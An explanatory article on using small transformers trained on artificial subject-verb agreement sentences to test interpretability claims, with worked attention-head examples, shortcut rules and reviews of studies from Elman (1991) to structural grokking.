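# Small transformers trained on subject-verb agreement as a test of interpretability claims

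## Subject-verb agreement, transformers and the reasons for studying small ones

Subject-verb agreement is the requirement that a verb have the same grammatical number as its subject. English shows it mostly in the present tense, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linguists have long used it as a compact test of whether people, and later machines, are sensitive to sentence structure. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs, also use it to test their own methods. They train very small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) on artificial sentences in which a verb must match its subject, and then check whether their methods correctly describe what the network does. Because the researchers wrote the language, they can show that an account of the network is wrong more easily than they could with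 a model trained on the internet.

### Agreement and attractors

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The subject is "the keys to the cabinet", and the verb must agree with its head noun, "keys", which is plural. But the noun right before the verb is "cabinet", which is singular. "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun other than the subject whose position could mislead the choice of verb form. An attractor is most likely to mislead when its number differs from the subject's, and Linzen and colleagues use the term only for that case. Psychologists have also documented such errors in human speech since the early 1990s, and speakers make them much more often when the attractor is plural.

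Several shortcuts give the right verb form in most sentences without using sentence structure. One is to look only at the last few words, which fails because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb. There are ten in "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". Another is to agree with the most recent noun, which wrongly gives "the keys to the cabinet is". A third is to agree with the first noun, which gets that sentence right but fails on "by the dancers the singer sings". Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, call the last two shortcuts AGREE-RECENT and AGREE-FIRST, and the correct rule AGREE-SUBJECT.

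Two sentence openings from Linzen and colleagues show why no rule based only on the order of the nouns can predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the toys of the boy", the verb should be plural because its subject is "the toys". After "the toys that the boy", it should be singular because "the boy" is the subject of a new clause, as in "the toys that the boy likes". The nouns and their order are the same in both openings, but replacing the function word "of" with "that" changes the structure and therefore which noun the verb must agree with.

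However, the shortcuts usually work on ordinary text. When Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns before each verb, in order, it still chose the right verb number in about 95 per cent of cases. A high score on a random sample of English is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about subjects.

### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into three tokens (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*), while toy models usually have one token per word. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when the token occurs. The embedding and some information about word order form the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position. Every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework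 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another.

Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head copies information from some positions to others. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the quantity

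$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and determine which positions the information comes from. The head computes them for each sentence by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vector at every position up to $i$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are the same for all sentences, determine what the head copies and in what form it adds it. The second kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. It can combine information already present at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

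After "the keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", which starts as the embedding of "cabinet" alone, with no information about "keys". Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer without any layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, so it would favour "is" after "cabinet" whatever came earlier. Adding MLP layers would not help. Some attention head must therefore carry the subject's number to the last position, either directly or through a position in between. One layer of attention is enough for patterns of the form "keys … cabinet are", in which an earlier token raises the probability of a particular next token. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams.

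During training, the model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token. Each time, the training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error in that context. Nobody tells the model what a plural is, and grammatical number matters only because it helps predict a few words, chiefly the verb. To test agreement after training, experimenters compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", or the probabilities of two whole sentences that differ only in the verb form.

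The weights start at random values, and the training sentences usually come in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in seed can reach the same accuracy with different weights, and sometimes they solve the task in different ways.

### From Elman's grammar to Wikipedia

Toy models of agreement are much older than the transformer. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar with a lexicon of 23 items. The network processes one word at a time and carries a vector of 70 numbers forward from each word to the next. In this grammar, verbs agreed with their subjects, and relative clauses could contain further relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Each word had an arbitrary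 code, so nothing in the input marked "boys" as a noun or as plural.

The network could not learn the task when Elman gave it the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with 10,000 simple sentences and then raised the share of complex ones to 25, 50 and 75 per cent. (Linzen and colleagues note that later work has questioned some of his conclusions about when such networks learn.) He then examined the internal vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second direction, the two sentences separate at the first noun, stay apart throughout the relative clause, and converge at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters for any prediction. A memory for number would be expected to produce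 this pattern, but the evidence is only observational because Elman did not alter the vectors to see whether the verb would change.

To study the question in natural text, Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, each cut off before a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. Its overall error rate was 0.83 per cent. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun whose number differs from the subject's, the rate rose to 6.5 per cent for singular subjects and 5.4 per cent for plural ones. With four attractors it was 17.6 per cent, compared with as much as 84 per cent for networks given only the nouns.

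This LSTM was trained explicitly to predict the verb's number. A similar network trained only to predict the next word did much worse, with an overall error rate of 6.78 per cent and below-chance results on the hardest sentences. Even a Google language model with about a billion parameters erred in 28.5 per cent of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not provide enough signal to learn agreement.

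That conclusion did not last long. Millière recounts that Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent language models could get agreement right even in grammatical nonsense sentences, where word meanings offer no hint. Goldberg then reported in 2019, by the same account, that BERT, an early transformer, was nearly perfect on the task, with no noticeable decline as the number of attractors grew. The test from the 2016 work survived. It sorts sentences by how badly the shortcuts fail on them and measures the error rate in each group.

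### Why go back to toy sentences

Once language models chose the right verb nearly every time, the open question was how they do it. A large model trained on natural text is an awkward place to start looking for the answer. Elhage and colleagues reached the same conclusion about transformers in general and started with models of at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96.

Hobbs and McCoy trained models that are typical of today's toy transformers for agreement. Each model has two layers with four attention heads per layer, vectors of 256 numbers, and about 1.6 million parameters. The training language has 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each in a singular and a plural form, and four templates, which are sentence patterns that a program fills in from word lists. The shortest template gives "the singer sings" and the longest "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". Each training run uses 12,000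 sentences. Hobbs and McCoy were interested in how children might acquire agreement, but their design also has the properties that interpretability researchers want.

First, the experimenter knows the relevant variables for every sentence, because the program that fills the template records which noun is the subject and the number of the subject and of each attractor. Linzen and colleagues needed an automatic parser to sort their test sentences, and when they read through the errors, many had little to do with structure. In "the ship that the player drives has", the networks seem to have processed "drives" as a plural noun. In "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", the writer had treated a plural phrase as singular. A toy language has no such cases, which makes errors easy to interpret but removes part of the problem that models of real English have to solve.

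Generating the data gives researchers control over which sentences a model sees, as well as clean labels. In each of Hobbs and McCoy's training sentences, all the nouns have the same number, so AGREE-SUBJECT, AGREE-RECENT and AGREE-FIRST fit the training data equally well and only the test sentences distinguish them. For each verb, they also kept ten nouns from ever appearing as its subject. Nobody could guarantee such absences in a corpus of natural text. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses a different artificial grammar, which has four sentence forms with 80,000 strings each, and its dataset contains all 320,000 strings rather than a sample. The drawback of this control is that template sentences have regularities no natural language has, such as a subject that only ever occupies a few fixed positions, and a model may learn to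 depend on them.

Small models are also quick to retrain. Linzen and colleagues trained their number-prediction network 20 times but their language model only once, because it was slow to train. Ten years later, Hobbs and McCoy trained ten models at each of 32 settings of their training data, 320 in total, and *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* reports on 100 independently initialised models. A mechanism found in one trained model might be what the task requires or an accident of the random seed, and researchers can only find out which by training more models. However, the variation between small training runs is a poor guide to the variation between large ones.

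Finally, experimenters can test a small model exhaustively. A model with eight attention heads has $2^8 = 256$ subsets of heads, and experimenters can switch off each subset in turn. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and therefore about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, had to add heads one at a time, keeping those that helped, and warns that such a search can miss heads that matter only in combination. Experimenters can also test every input. Hobbs and McCoy's longest template has three noun slots with 80 word forms each and two prepositions with two options each, which makes about two million sentence beginnings, and a small model can process them all. The results of such a test are guaranteed only for the grammar tested, not for sentences outside it.

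The model and the language involve further simplifications, each with a cost of its own.

| Simplification | What it makes easier | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One token per word | Each noun's number enters at a single position | Spelling cues such as the plural -s, and words that span several tokens |
| A small vocabulary | Every noun occurs often in training | The thousands of rare nouns whose number a model must infer from little evidence |
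| Present-tense verbs only | Every sentence tests agreement | The many English verbs, such as most past-tense forms, that do not show number |
| No word meanings | The model cannot guess the subject from sense | Cues such as that people, not capitals, eat pizza |
| One or two layers | There are few routes from subject to verb | Solutions that need many successive steps |
| No MLP layers, in some models | Attention heads account for all processing between embedding and output | The part of the transformer that Elhage and colleagues found hardest to analyse |

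Elman acknowledged several of these limitations in 1991. He had tested generalisation only in a limited way, and his grammar covered very little of natural language and had no semantics.

### Known variables and unknown mechanism

Someone who writes a grammar for this task knows the task's variables, which are the subject's number, the attractor's number and the correct verb. They don't thereby know the trained model's mechanism, meaning the steps by which its weights turn a sentence into a choice of verb, because the weights were learned in training and no one designed them.

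Perfect behaviour does not settle the matter either. Take a language whose only template is "the NOUN to the NOUN", followed by a verb. Let $s$ stand for the number of the subject and $a$ for that of the attractor, with $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular, and suppose that the model picks the plural verb when the sum of what its heads add at the last position is positive. In one imaginary network a single head copies the subject's number, so the sum is $s$. In another, three heads share the work. The first attends equally to both nouns and adds $(s+a)/2$, the second attends to the subject and adds $s/2$, and the third attends to the attractor and adds $-a/2$. The total is

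$$\frac{s+a}{2} + \frac{s}{2} - \frac{a}{2} = s .$$

The two networks give the same output for every sentence of the language, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Their mechanisms differ, but even an experimenter who looks inside the networks can miss this. On "the keys to the cabinet" ($s=+1$, $a=-1$), the first of the three heads adds zero, so switching it off changes nothing. An experimenter who tried only this sentence would conclude that the head is irrelevant. But on "the keys to the cabinets" the other two heads cancel out and the first supplies the entire total, so without it the model scores "is" and "are" equally.

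The known variables provide a standard for judging interpretability claims. If a researcher claims that some vector encodes the subject's number, they can check the claim against the true value, which the template gives for every sentence. Elman saw a similar advantage in studying an artificial system. His network's good performance made it reasonable to believe that it represented number and structure internally, and he could also inspect those representations.

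Claims about toy models of agreement come in four kinds that need different evidence. Millière sorts studies of syntax in language models into three types. Behavioural studies look at a model's outputs, probing studies try to decode information from its internal vectors, and interventional studies change those vectors and observe the effect. The first three kinds of claim below correspond roughly to these methods, and no single method is enough to support the fourth.

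1. **The model learned the rule.** Its choices follow the subject's number on sentences where the shortcuts give a different answer, including kinds of sentence absent from training.
2. **The model represents number.** A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors, can recover the subject's number from them. Elman's second component is an early relative of this kind of evidence.
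3. **The model uses that representation.** If an experimenter alters the encoded number and leaves the rest alone, the verb changes accordingly. This does not follow from the second claim. Elman noticed that his network kept successive relative clauses apart in its internal state although the prediction task did not require it, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) takes up the same gap in transformers trained on strings of brackets.
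4. **One mechanism explains its behaviour.** A single circuit, a set of components working together, produces the right verb on all the sentences that the model gets right. A model could pass the other three tests and still handle short sentences with one head and long ones with another, or switch methods when an attractor appears.

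## A worked example of how a small transformer can solve agreement

A transformer with a single attention head can choose the right verb after "the keys to the cabinet", and it is small enough to compute by hand. The model below is an untrained illustration whose weights have round values to keep the arithmetic short. Its success is not evidence that trained models work the same way, but its mechanism, unlike theirs, is fully known.

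### One head and six tokens

The six input tokens are the five words and a final verb token, a placeholder where the model must answer "plural" or "singular". Each token has a number value $n_j$, which is $+1$ for a plural noun, $-1$ for a singular noun and $0$ for everything else. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a similar coding in a pretrained language model, where a head writes the subject's number along a single direction, negative for singular and positive for plural.

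To compute its attention weights, the head first gives each position $j$ a score, as seen from position $i$:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) .$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at position $i$ into a query and $W_K$ turns the vector at position $j$ into a key. The score is their dot product. (Most implementations also divide it by the square root of the head's dimension, which only changes the scale.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

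$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}} .$$

Suppose that, seen from the verb token, "keys" has a score of 6 and the other five tokens, including the verb token itself, have a score of 0. Since $e^6 \approx 403.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weight on "keys" is $403.4/408.4 \approx 0.988$, and each of the others gets about 0.002. The head adds up the number values in these proportions. Only the two nouns have a value other than zero, so the number signal at the verb token is

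$$\frac{403.4 \times (+1) + 1 \times (-1)}{408.4} \approx +0.985 .$$

The signal is positive, so the model answers "plural".

If the model uses the signal as its score for the plural verb and the negative of the signal as its score for the singular one, it gives the plural verb a probability of about 0.88. Multiplying the head's output by three would make the model more confident, raising this probability to 0.997, but wouldn't change its accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the signal.

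### Removing the link to the subject

Suppose we stop the verb token from attending to "keys" by leaving that position out of the softmax. The other five tokens all have a score of 0, so each gets a weight of 0.2. Only "cabinet" has a number value, so the signal becomes $0.2 \times (-1) = -0.2$ and the model incorrectly outputs "singular".

However, the model still answers "plural" for "the keys to the cabinets" after the same cut, with a signal of $+0.2$, even though no information about the subject reaches the verb token. The effect of the cut therefore only becomes clear when averaged over sentences whose attractors are singular or plural at random.

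With one attractor, the model is right whenever the attractor matches the subject, which is half the time. With two, both match in a quarter of cases and both differ in another quarter. In the remaining half they cancel out and the model guesses, so its accuracy is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Accuracy stays at 50 per cent however many attractors there are, because their grammatical number is unrelated to the subject's.

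This depends on how the experimenter generates the sentences. If all the nouns in a sentence have the same number, as in the training data of Hobbs and McCoy, the model without the link still gets every sentence with an attractor right. Researchers make the same cut in trained models, where they call it attention knockout. In the agreement experiment of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, it reduced accuracy to about chance in three of four training runs.

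### Where the score of 6 comes from

So far we have assumed the score on "keys". If every sentence starts with "the" and the subject noun, position alone can produce it. Suppose the starting vector's information about word order includes a coordinate that is 1 at position 2 and 0 everywhere else. If $W_K$ reads out this coordinate and $W_Q$ produces a 6 at the verb token, the score is 6 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, regardless of the words in those positions. One layer with one head is enough. Elhage and colleagues found that trained one-layer models tend to have a few heads that attend mainly by position, though these heads favour positions at a certain distance from the current token rather than a fixed place in the sentence.

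A one-head solution exists, but training may not reach a good one. Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, trained one-layer, one-head transformers on sentences such as "The keys on the table are", as a baseline for a different kind of attention that physical hardware could carry out. On sentences whose attractor disagreed with the subject, the median accuracy over 50 seeds was 95.49 per cent, but 12 of the 50 runs ended below 85 per cent. In five runs examined more closely, one of which had failed to train properly, the verb's average attention weight on correct answers was 0.59 for the subject and 0.24 for the attractor. These weights are far from 0.988 and 0.002, but they would still give the right answer in the hand-built model, because the difference $0.59 - 0.24 = 0.35$ has the right sign. The trained models also have an MLP layer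 after the attention layer, so the attention weights alone do not determine their answers.

A head can also attend to the right word and still fail. "Fish" and "deer" have the same singular and plural form, so in the hand-built model their number value would have to be 0. After "the fish by the tanks", the weight of 0.988 on "fish" contributes nothing, and the 0.002 on "tanks" determines the verb. In Pasqualetti and Guo's oscillator models, which share the rest of the architecture, nearly all the errors had "fish" or "deer" as the subject, and the scores for these errors were much closer to zero than the scores for correct answers. They report similar errors for the ordinary transformers that trained successfully.

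### When a phrase comes before the subject

Attending to position 2 fails in "by the dancers the singer sings" because that position contains "the", which has no number. Most of the attention weight goes there, the tiny weights on "dancers" and "singer" cancel out, and the model does no better than chance. A better solution uses two layers. The first marks nouns that belong to a prepositional phrase, and the second attends to a noun without a mark.

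In this small language, a noun belongs to a prepositional phrase exactly when a preposition stands two tokens before it, as in "by the dancers". So let the first-layer head give a score of 6 to the token two places back and 0 to all others. It copies a value that is 1 for prepositions and 0 for other words, and adds it to the residual stream as a mark. A noun such as "dancers" then has a mark close to 1, and "singer" has one close to 0. In the second layer, the score seen from the verb token is 6 times the difference between a noun flag (1 for nouns, 0 for other tokens) and the mark. For "by the dancers the singer" this gives:

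| Position | Token | Mark from layer 1 | Score in layer 2 | Weight | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by | 1.000 | −6.00 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| 2 | the | 0.500 | −3.00 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 3 | dancers | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.0026 | +1 |
| 4 | the | 0.002 | −0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 5 | singer | 0.002 | 5.99 | 0.9924 | −1 |
| 6 | verb token | 0.002 | −0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The first two tokens have unusual marks because there is nothing two places before them and the first-layer head's weights must still sum to one. These marks don't affect the signal, since neither token has a number value. The signal is $0.0026 - 0.9924 \approx -0.990$, so the model outputs "singular". With the same weights, "the keys to the cabinet" again gives $+0.985$.

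The first layer's additions to the residual stream change the second layer's keys, and therefore where the second head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. They found it in a trained two-layer model, where a first-layer head supplied information about the previous token. They also report often seeing heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two tokens back, so a trained model might well mark its nouns in some other way.

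The two-layer solution is more general than the positional one, but it computes "the noun outside any prepositional phrase", which isn't always the subject of the next verb. After "the toys of the boy", that noun is the subject, "toys". After "the toys that the boy", neither noun has a mark, so each gets a weight of about 0.50 and the signal is zero, although the next verb should be singular to agree with "boy".

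### Are two layers necessary?

A single head in a single layer is enough for a few fixed templates. Hobbs and McCoy's four templates put the subject in position 2 or position 5. It is in position 5 only when the sentence starts with a preposition, and in those sentences position 2 contains "the". The head can therefore find the subject by giving its highest score to a noun in position 2, a lower score to a noun in position 5 and a still lower score to nouns elsewhere. If each of these scores is 6 below the previous one, the signal on "by the swimmers the singer by the dancers" is about $-0.99$. The head doesn't need to know which nouns follow a preposition in any of the four templates.

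This head fails once the language includes adjectives. "The old singer by the dancers" needs a singular verb, and "by the singer the old dancers" needs a plural one. Both openings contain the same six words, with "singer" in position 3 and "dancers" in position 6. In a one-layer model, a noun's score depends only on the noun, its position and the verb token, so a single head gives the two nouns the same relative weight in both openings. The other words can push the answer towards singular or plural, but not in a way that gives the right verb for both these openings and the versions with the numbers swapped ("the old singers by the dancer" and "by the singers the old dancer").

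Let $x$ be what the two nouns together contribute when the first is singular and the second plural, and $y$ what they contribute in the opposite case. Let $c_1$ be the contribution of the other words when the subject comes first, and $c_2$ their contribution when the phrase does. (The division in the softmax doesn't matter here, because it cannot change a sign.) The four correct answers require

$$x + c_1 < 0 < y + c_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y + c_2 < 0 < x + c_2 .$$

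The first condition implies $x < y$ and the second implies $y < x$, so they cannot both hold. A single head without an MLP layer can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, whatever its weights. The two-layer solution gets all four cases right.

A second head in the same layer would also be enough. The first head would attend to the noun in position 3 but score "by" in position 1 even higher. The second would attend to the noun in position 6 but score "by" in position 4 even higher. In each opening, one head would then put nearly all its attention weight on "by", which has no grammatical number, and the other head would determine the verb. Elhage and colleagues describe trained heads that similarly default to certain tokens when no token matches.

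For some tasks, extra heads do not make up for a missing layer. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth* (2024) constructs a small reasoning task with four equally likely sequences, on which a single-layer transformer can get at most three quarters right however many heads it has. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat the token that followed it. Neither proof is about agreement, and a toy language with short, rigid sentences may have plenty of regularities that a single layer can use.

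A two-layer model also doesn't necessarily use its layers in sequence. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) makes this point about a different toy task, completing sentences like "Mary and John went out and John gave a drink to" with the right name. If the second layer doesn't depend on the output of the first, a model with two layers of one head each is equivalent to a model with one layer of two heads. The number of layers in a trained agreement model is therefore weak evidence of which of these solutions it contains.

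### Four rules and their error patterns

Accuracy alone can exclude some mechanisms if the test sentences vary in the right way. Take sentences that start with the subject, followed by zero to three prepositional phrases whose nouns are singular or plural with equal probability. Four simple rules would have these accuracies, in per cent:

| Rule | No attractor | 1 attractor | 2 attractors | 3 attractors |
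|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the subject | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agree with the first noun | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agree with the most recent noun | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Agree with the majority of nouns, ties broken at random | 100 | 75 | 75 | 68.75 |

"Attractor" here includes nouns that match the subject. The first two rows are identical because the subject is always the first noun. When there are attractors, the most recent noun is the last one, and it matches the subject half the time.

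The majority rule takes a little more work. With one attractor, a match gives the right answer and a mismatch gives a tie, so the accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 75$ per cent. With two, the rule fails only when both differ from the subject, which happens a quarter of the time. With three there are eight equally likely combinations. In four of them at least two attractors match and the rule is right. In three, exactly one matches, which makes a tie of two against two. In the last, all three differ and outvote the subject. The accuracy is

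$$\frac48 + \frac38 \times \frac12 = \frac{11}{16} = 68.75 \text{ per cent.}$$

A test with only one and two attractors would miss this decline, though it would still show the drop from sentences without any.

The one-head model can follow either the subject rule or the majority rule, depending on the score it gives the subject. If that score is 0 instead of 6, the head averages over all the tokens, and the sign of the average is the majority vote. With a score of 1, the subject counts for $e^1 \approx 2.7$ attractors. The model is then right in every sentence with up to two attractors. With three, it fails only when all of them disagree with the subject, which gives 87.5 per cent in the last column. Even with a score of 6, the model would fail if there were 404 opposing attractors. A model that attends to the subject, but not strongly enough, can therefore lose accuracy as attractors accumulate.

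Equal accuracy at every attractor count excludes the most-recent-noun and majority rules, but not "agree with the first noun". Separating that rule from the correct one requires sentences like "by the dancers the singer sings", in which another noun comes before the subject. If the two nouns have independent random numbers, the first-noun rule is right in 50 per cent of these sentences and the majority rule in 75 per cent. The most-recent-noun rule is right in all of them, because the subject is now the noun closest to the verb, so the test must also include subject-first sentences. Even Hobbs and McCoy's longest template, which has a phrase on each side of the subject, is not enough by itself, because "agree with the second noun" would score 100 per cent on it.

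The agreement model in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reached 99.2 to 99.4 per cent at every count from zero to three attractors, and the paper takes this to rule out a positional shortcut. The even scores do rule out agreement with the most recent noun. But if the template always puts the subject noun in position 2, a head could get the same scores with a positional shortcut, by attending to that position in every sentence.

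## Whether the model learned the rule or a substitute that fits the same sentences

A model that gets every training sentence right may have learned any rule that fits those sentences, and there is always more than one. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who hears someone call a blue triangle a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object". The learner's choice depends on inductive biases, the factors that favour one generalisation over another when the evidence allows both.

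Agreement data are ambiguous in the same way if all the nouns in each sentence have the same number, as in Hobbs and McCoy's training set. Testing on held-out sentences of this kind doesn't help, because the candidate rules give the same verb form for those too. The test needs sentences for which the rules give different forms. Researchers must also keep such sentences out of training if they want to see what a model does when the data fit more than one rule.

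Most of the experiments below test models on sentences whose attractors always differ in number from the subject. In the table of four rules above, where attractors were singular or plural at random, agreeing with the most recent noun scored 50 per cent. On these harder test sets it scores 0, and a score near 50 per cent means that the model consistently agrees with neither the subject nor the most recent noun. Such tests can only compare rules that the experimenter has thought of, and one widely used test set missed an obvious candidate.

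### Word pairings as the only clue

Hobbs and McCoy asked whether a model could find the right rule from word pairings alone. In English, "dog" is the subject of "barks" far more often than "couch" is. After enough sentences like "the dog on the couch barks", a learner could infer that the verb depends on "dog", and later that verbs in general depend on the subject noun. Hobbs and McCoy call this strategy collocational bootstrapping.

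They built such pairings into the training language of the two-layer models described earlier. To make a sentence, the program picks a verb at random and then draws its subject from a ranked list of nouns, in which the noun at rank $r$ has the probability

$$p(r) = \frac{K}{r^{\alpha}} .$$

The constant $K$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Distributions of this form, called Zipfian, are common in language. When $\alpha$ is 0, all the nouns on the list are equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows, the first few get more of the probability. Each verb has its own list of 30 nouns, which excludes the ten reserved for testing. Nouns in prepositional phrases come from the same list, but always with equal probability.

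At $\alpha = 0$, a verb's subjects and the nouns in the phrases around it have exactly the same distribution, so the pairings of nouns and verbs contain no clue to which noun is the subject. At $\alpha = 1.4$, a verb's most frequent subject fills the subject slot in 41 per cent of its sentences but any given phrase slot in only 3 per cent. A model trained to predict the next word can use this difference, because it has to predict which verb comes next as well as whether the verb is singular or plural, and the subject carries much more information about the choice of verb than the other nouns do.

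They trained ten models at each of 32 settings: the values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the limiting case in which each verb only ever has one subject. Each run used 80 per cent of its 12,000 sentences for training and lasted 1,200 steps, or four passes through the training data.

Hobbs and McCoy then tested each model on four sets of 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb form. All the sentences follow the longest template, with a phrase on each side of the subject. The sets differ in whether the verb occurred with these nouns in training and whether the nouns in the phrases match the subject in number. The hardest set includes "by the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", where the nouns in both phrases are plural and "hunts" never occurred with any of the three nouns in training. AGREE-FIRST and AGREE-RECENT both give the wrong answer for this sentence.

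With familiar pairings and matching nouns, the models were right nearly every time at all values of $\alpha$. The other three sets gave a more interesting pattern:

| $\alpha$ | Share of the most frequent subject | Familiar pairing, mismatching attractors | New pairing, matching attractors | New pairing, mismatching attractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Poor | High | Poor |
| 1.4 | 41% | High | High | Nearly perfect |
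| 3 | 83% | Nearly perfect | Lower | Poor |

At low $\alpha$, all singular nouns occur with much the same verbs, so a model can easily group them into a class and use the right verb form with a noun that never appeared next to that verb in training. But the training data give it no evidence about which noun in a sentence determines the verb form, and attractors cause it to make errors.

At high $\alpha$, the models learn strong associations between particular nouns and verbs that don't carry over to new pairs. Each verb form occurs in about 120 training sentences, and at $\alpha = 3$ its most frequent subject appears in about 100 of them. High scores on familiar pairings are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned agreement. A model that has memorised that "trades" follows "trader" will choose the right verb despite plural attractors without having learned anything about number.

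Around $\alpha = 1.4$, the most frequent subject accounts for about 49 of the 120 sentences, and the other 29 nouns share the rest. The pairings are regular enough to show which noun is the subject but too varied to memorise, and the models do well on all four sets.

The single positional head from the previous section could produce even the near-perfect scores, because the subject noun is in position 5 in every test sentence. Training was also shorter than in other work on this question, so the failures at low $\alpha$ might disappear with a longer run.

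Hobbs and McCoy then measured the same statistic in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They extracted 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults' speech to children up to age eight and fitted the formula to the 100 most frequent verbs. The best fit was $\alpha = 1.43$, and the value by age group fell from 1.46 in the first year to about 1.25 for the oldest children.

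Hobbs and McCoy warn against drawing strong conclusions from the striking match with 1.4. Their sentences differ from real speech in too many ways, and a simulation can show that a strategy could work, but not that children use it. They point out that children, and networks trained on speech to children, make attraction errors that a favourable $\alpha$ alone would not predict. The two numbers also aren't quite comparable, because with $\alpha = 1.43$ the most frequent subject accounts for about 42 per cent of the total if there are 30 nouns, but about 35 per cent if there are 10,000.

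### How the answer changed between 2020 and 2024

Before these experiments, in 2020, McCoy and colleagues trained networks on ambiguous sentences and tested them on disambiguating ones, using a task called tense reinflection. The network receives a sentence in the past tense, such as "my zebra by the yaks swam", and must put it in the present. "Swam" has the same form for singular and plural, so the network must use the nouns to determine the new verb's number. In training, AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT always gave the same answer.

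McCoy and colleagues trained 100 recurrent networks of each type. All the types that read the sentence word by word and had learned the training task chose the right main verb in 0 to 5 per cent of the test sentences (medians over the 100 runs). Most of the errors were the right verb in the wrong number, so the networks had learned to agree with the nearest noun. Only a network whose connections followed the correct syntax tree of each sentence did well, at 94 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 7 per cent when it used trees of a uniform shape instead.

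The ordinary networks were able to learn agreement. When the training sentences supported only one rule, they learned it with 91 per cent accuracy, whether it was AGREE-SUBJECT or AGREE-RECENT. The low scores came from networks trained on sentences that fit both rules.

McCoy and colleagues also describe how easily disambiguating evidence can enter the data unnoticed. They trained one type of network on tense reinflection together with a second task, turning statements into questions, whose examples did require sensitivity to structure. When the sentences in both tasks had the same kind of verb phrase, accuracy on tense reinflection rose to 99 per cent. They concluded that this apparent transfer of a general principle between tasks was probably spurious, because the question data happened to include sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", which directly demonstrate agreement with a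 distant subject.

Transformers at first seemed to do no better. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found that transformers relied on word order even more than comparable recurrent networks did across several grammatical tasks. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later argued that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on held-out sentences no longer improves. But if those sentences are as ambiguous as the training data, accuracy on them reaches its ceiling while the model may still be following the wrong rule.

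Murty and colleagues trained their models for 300,000 steps. On tense reinflection, average accuracy on the disambiguating sentences was below 50 per cent when earlier researchers would have stopped training, but it eventually rose to about 80 per cent. They called this delayed improvement structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for a network starting to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

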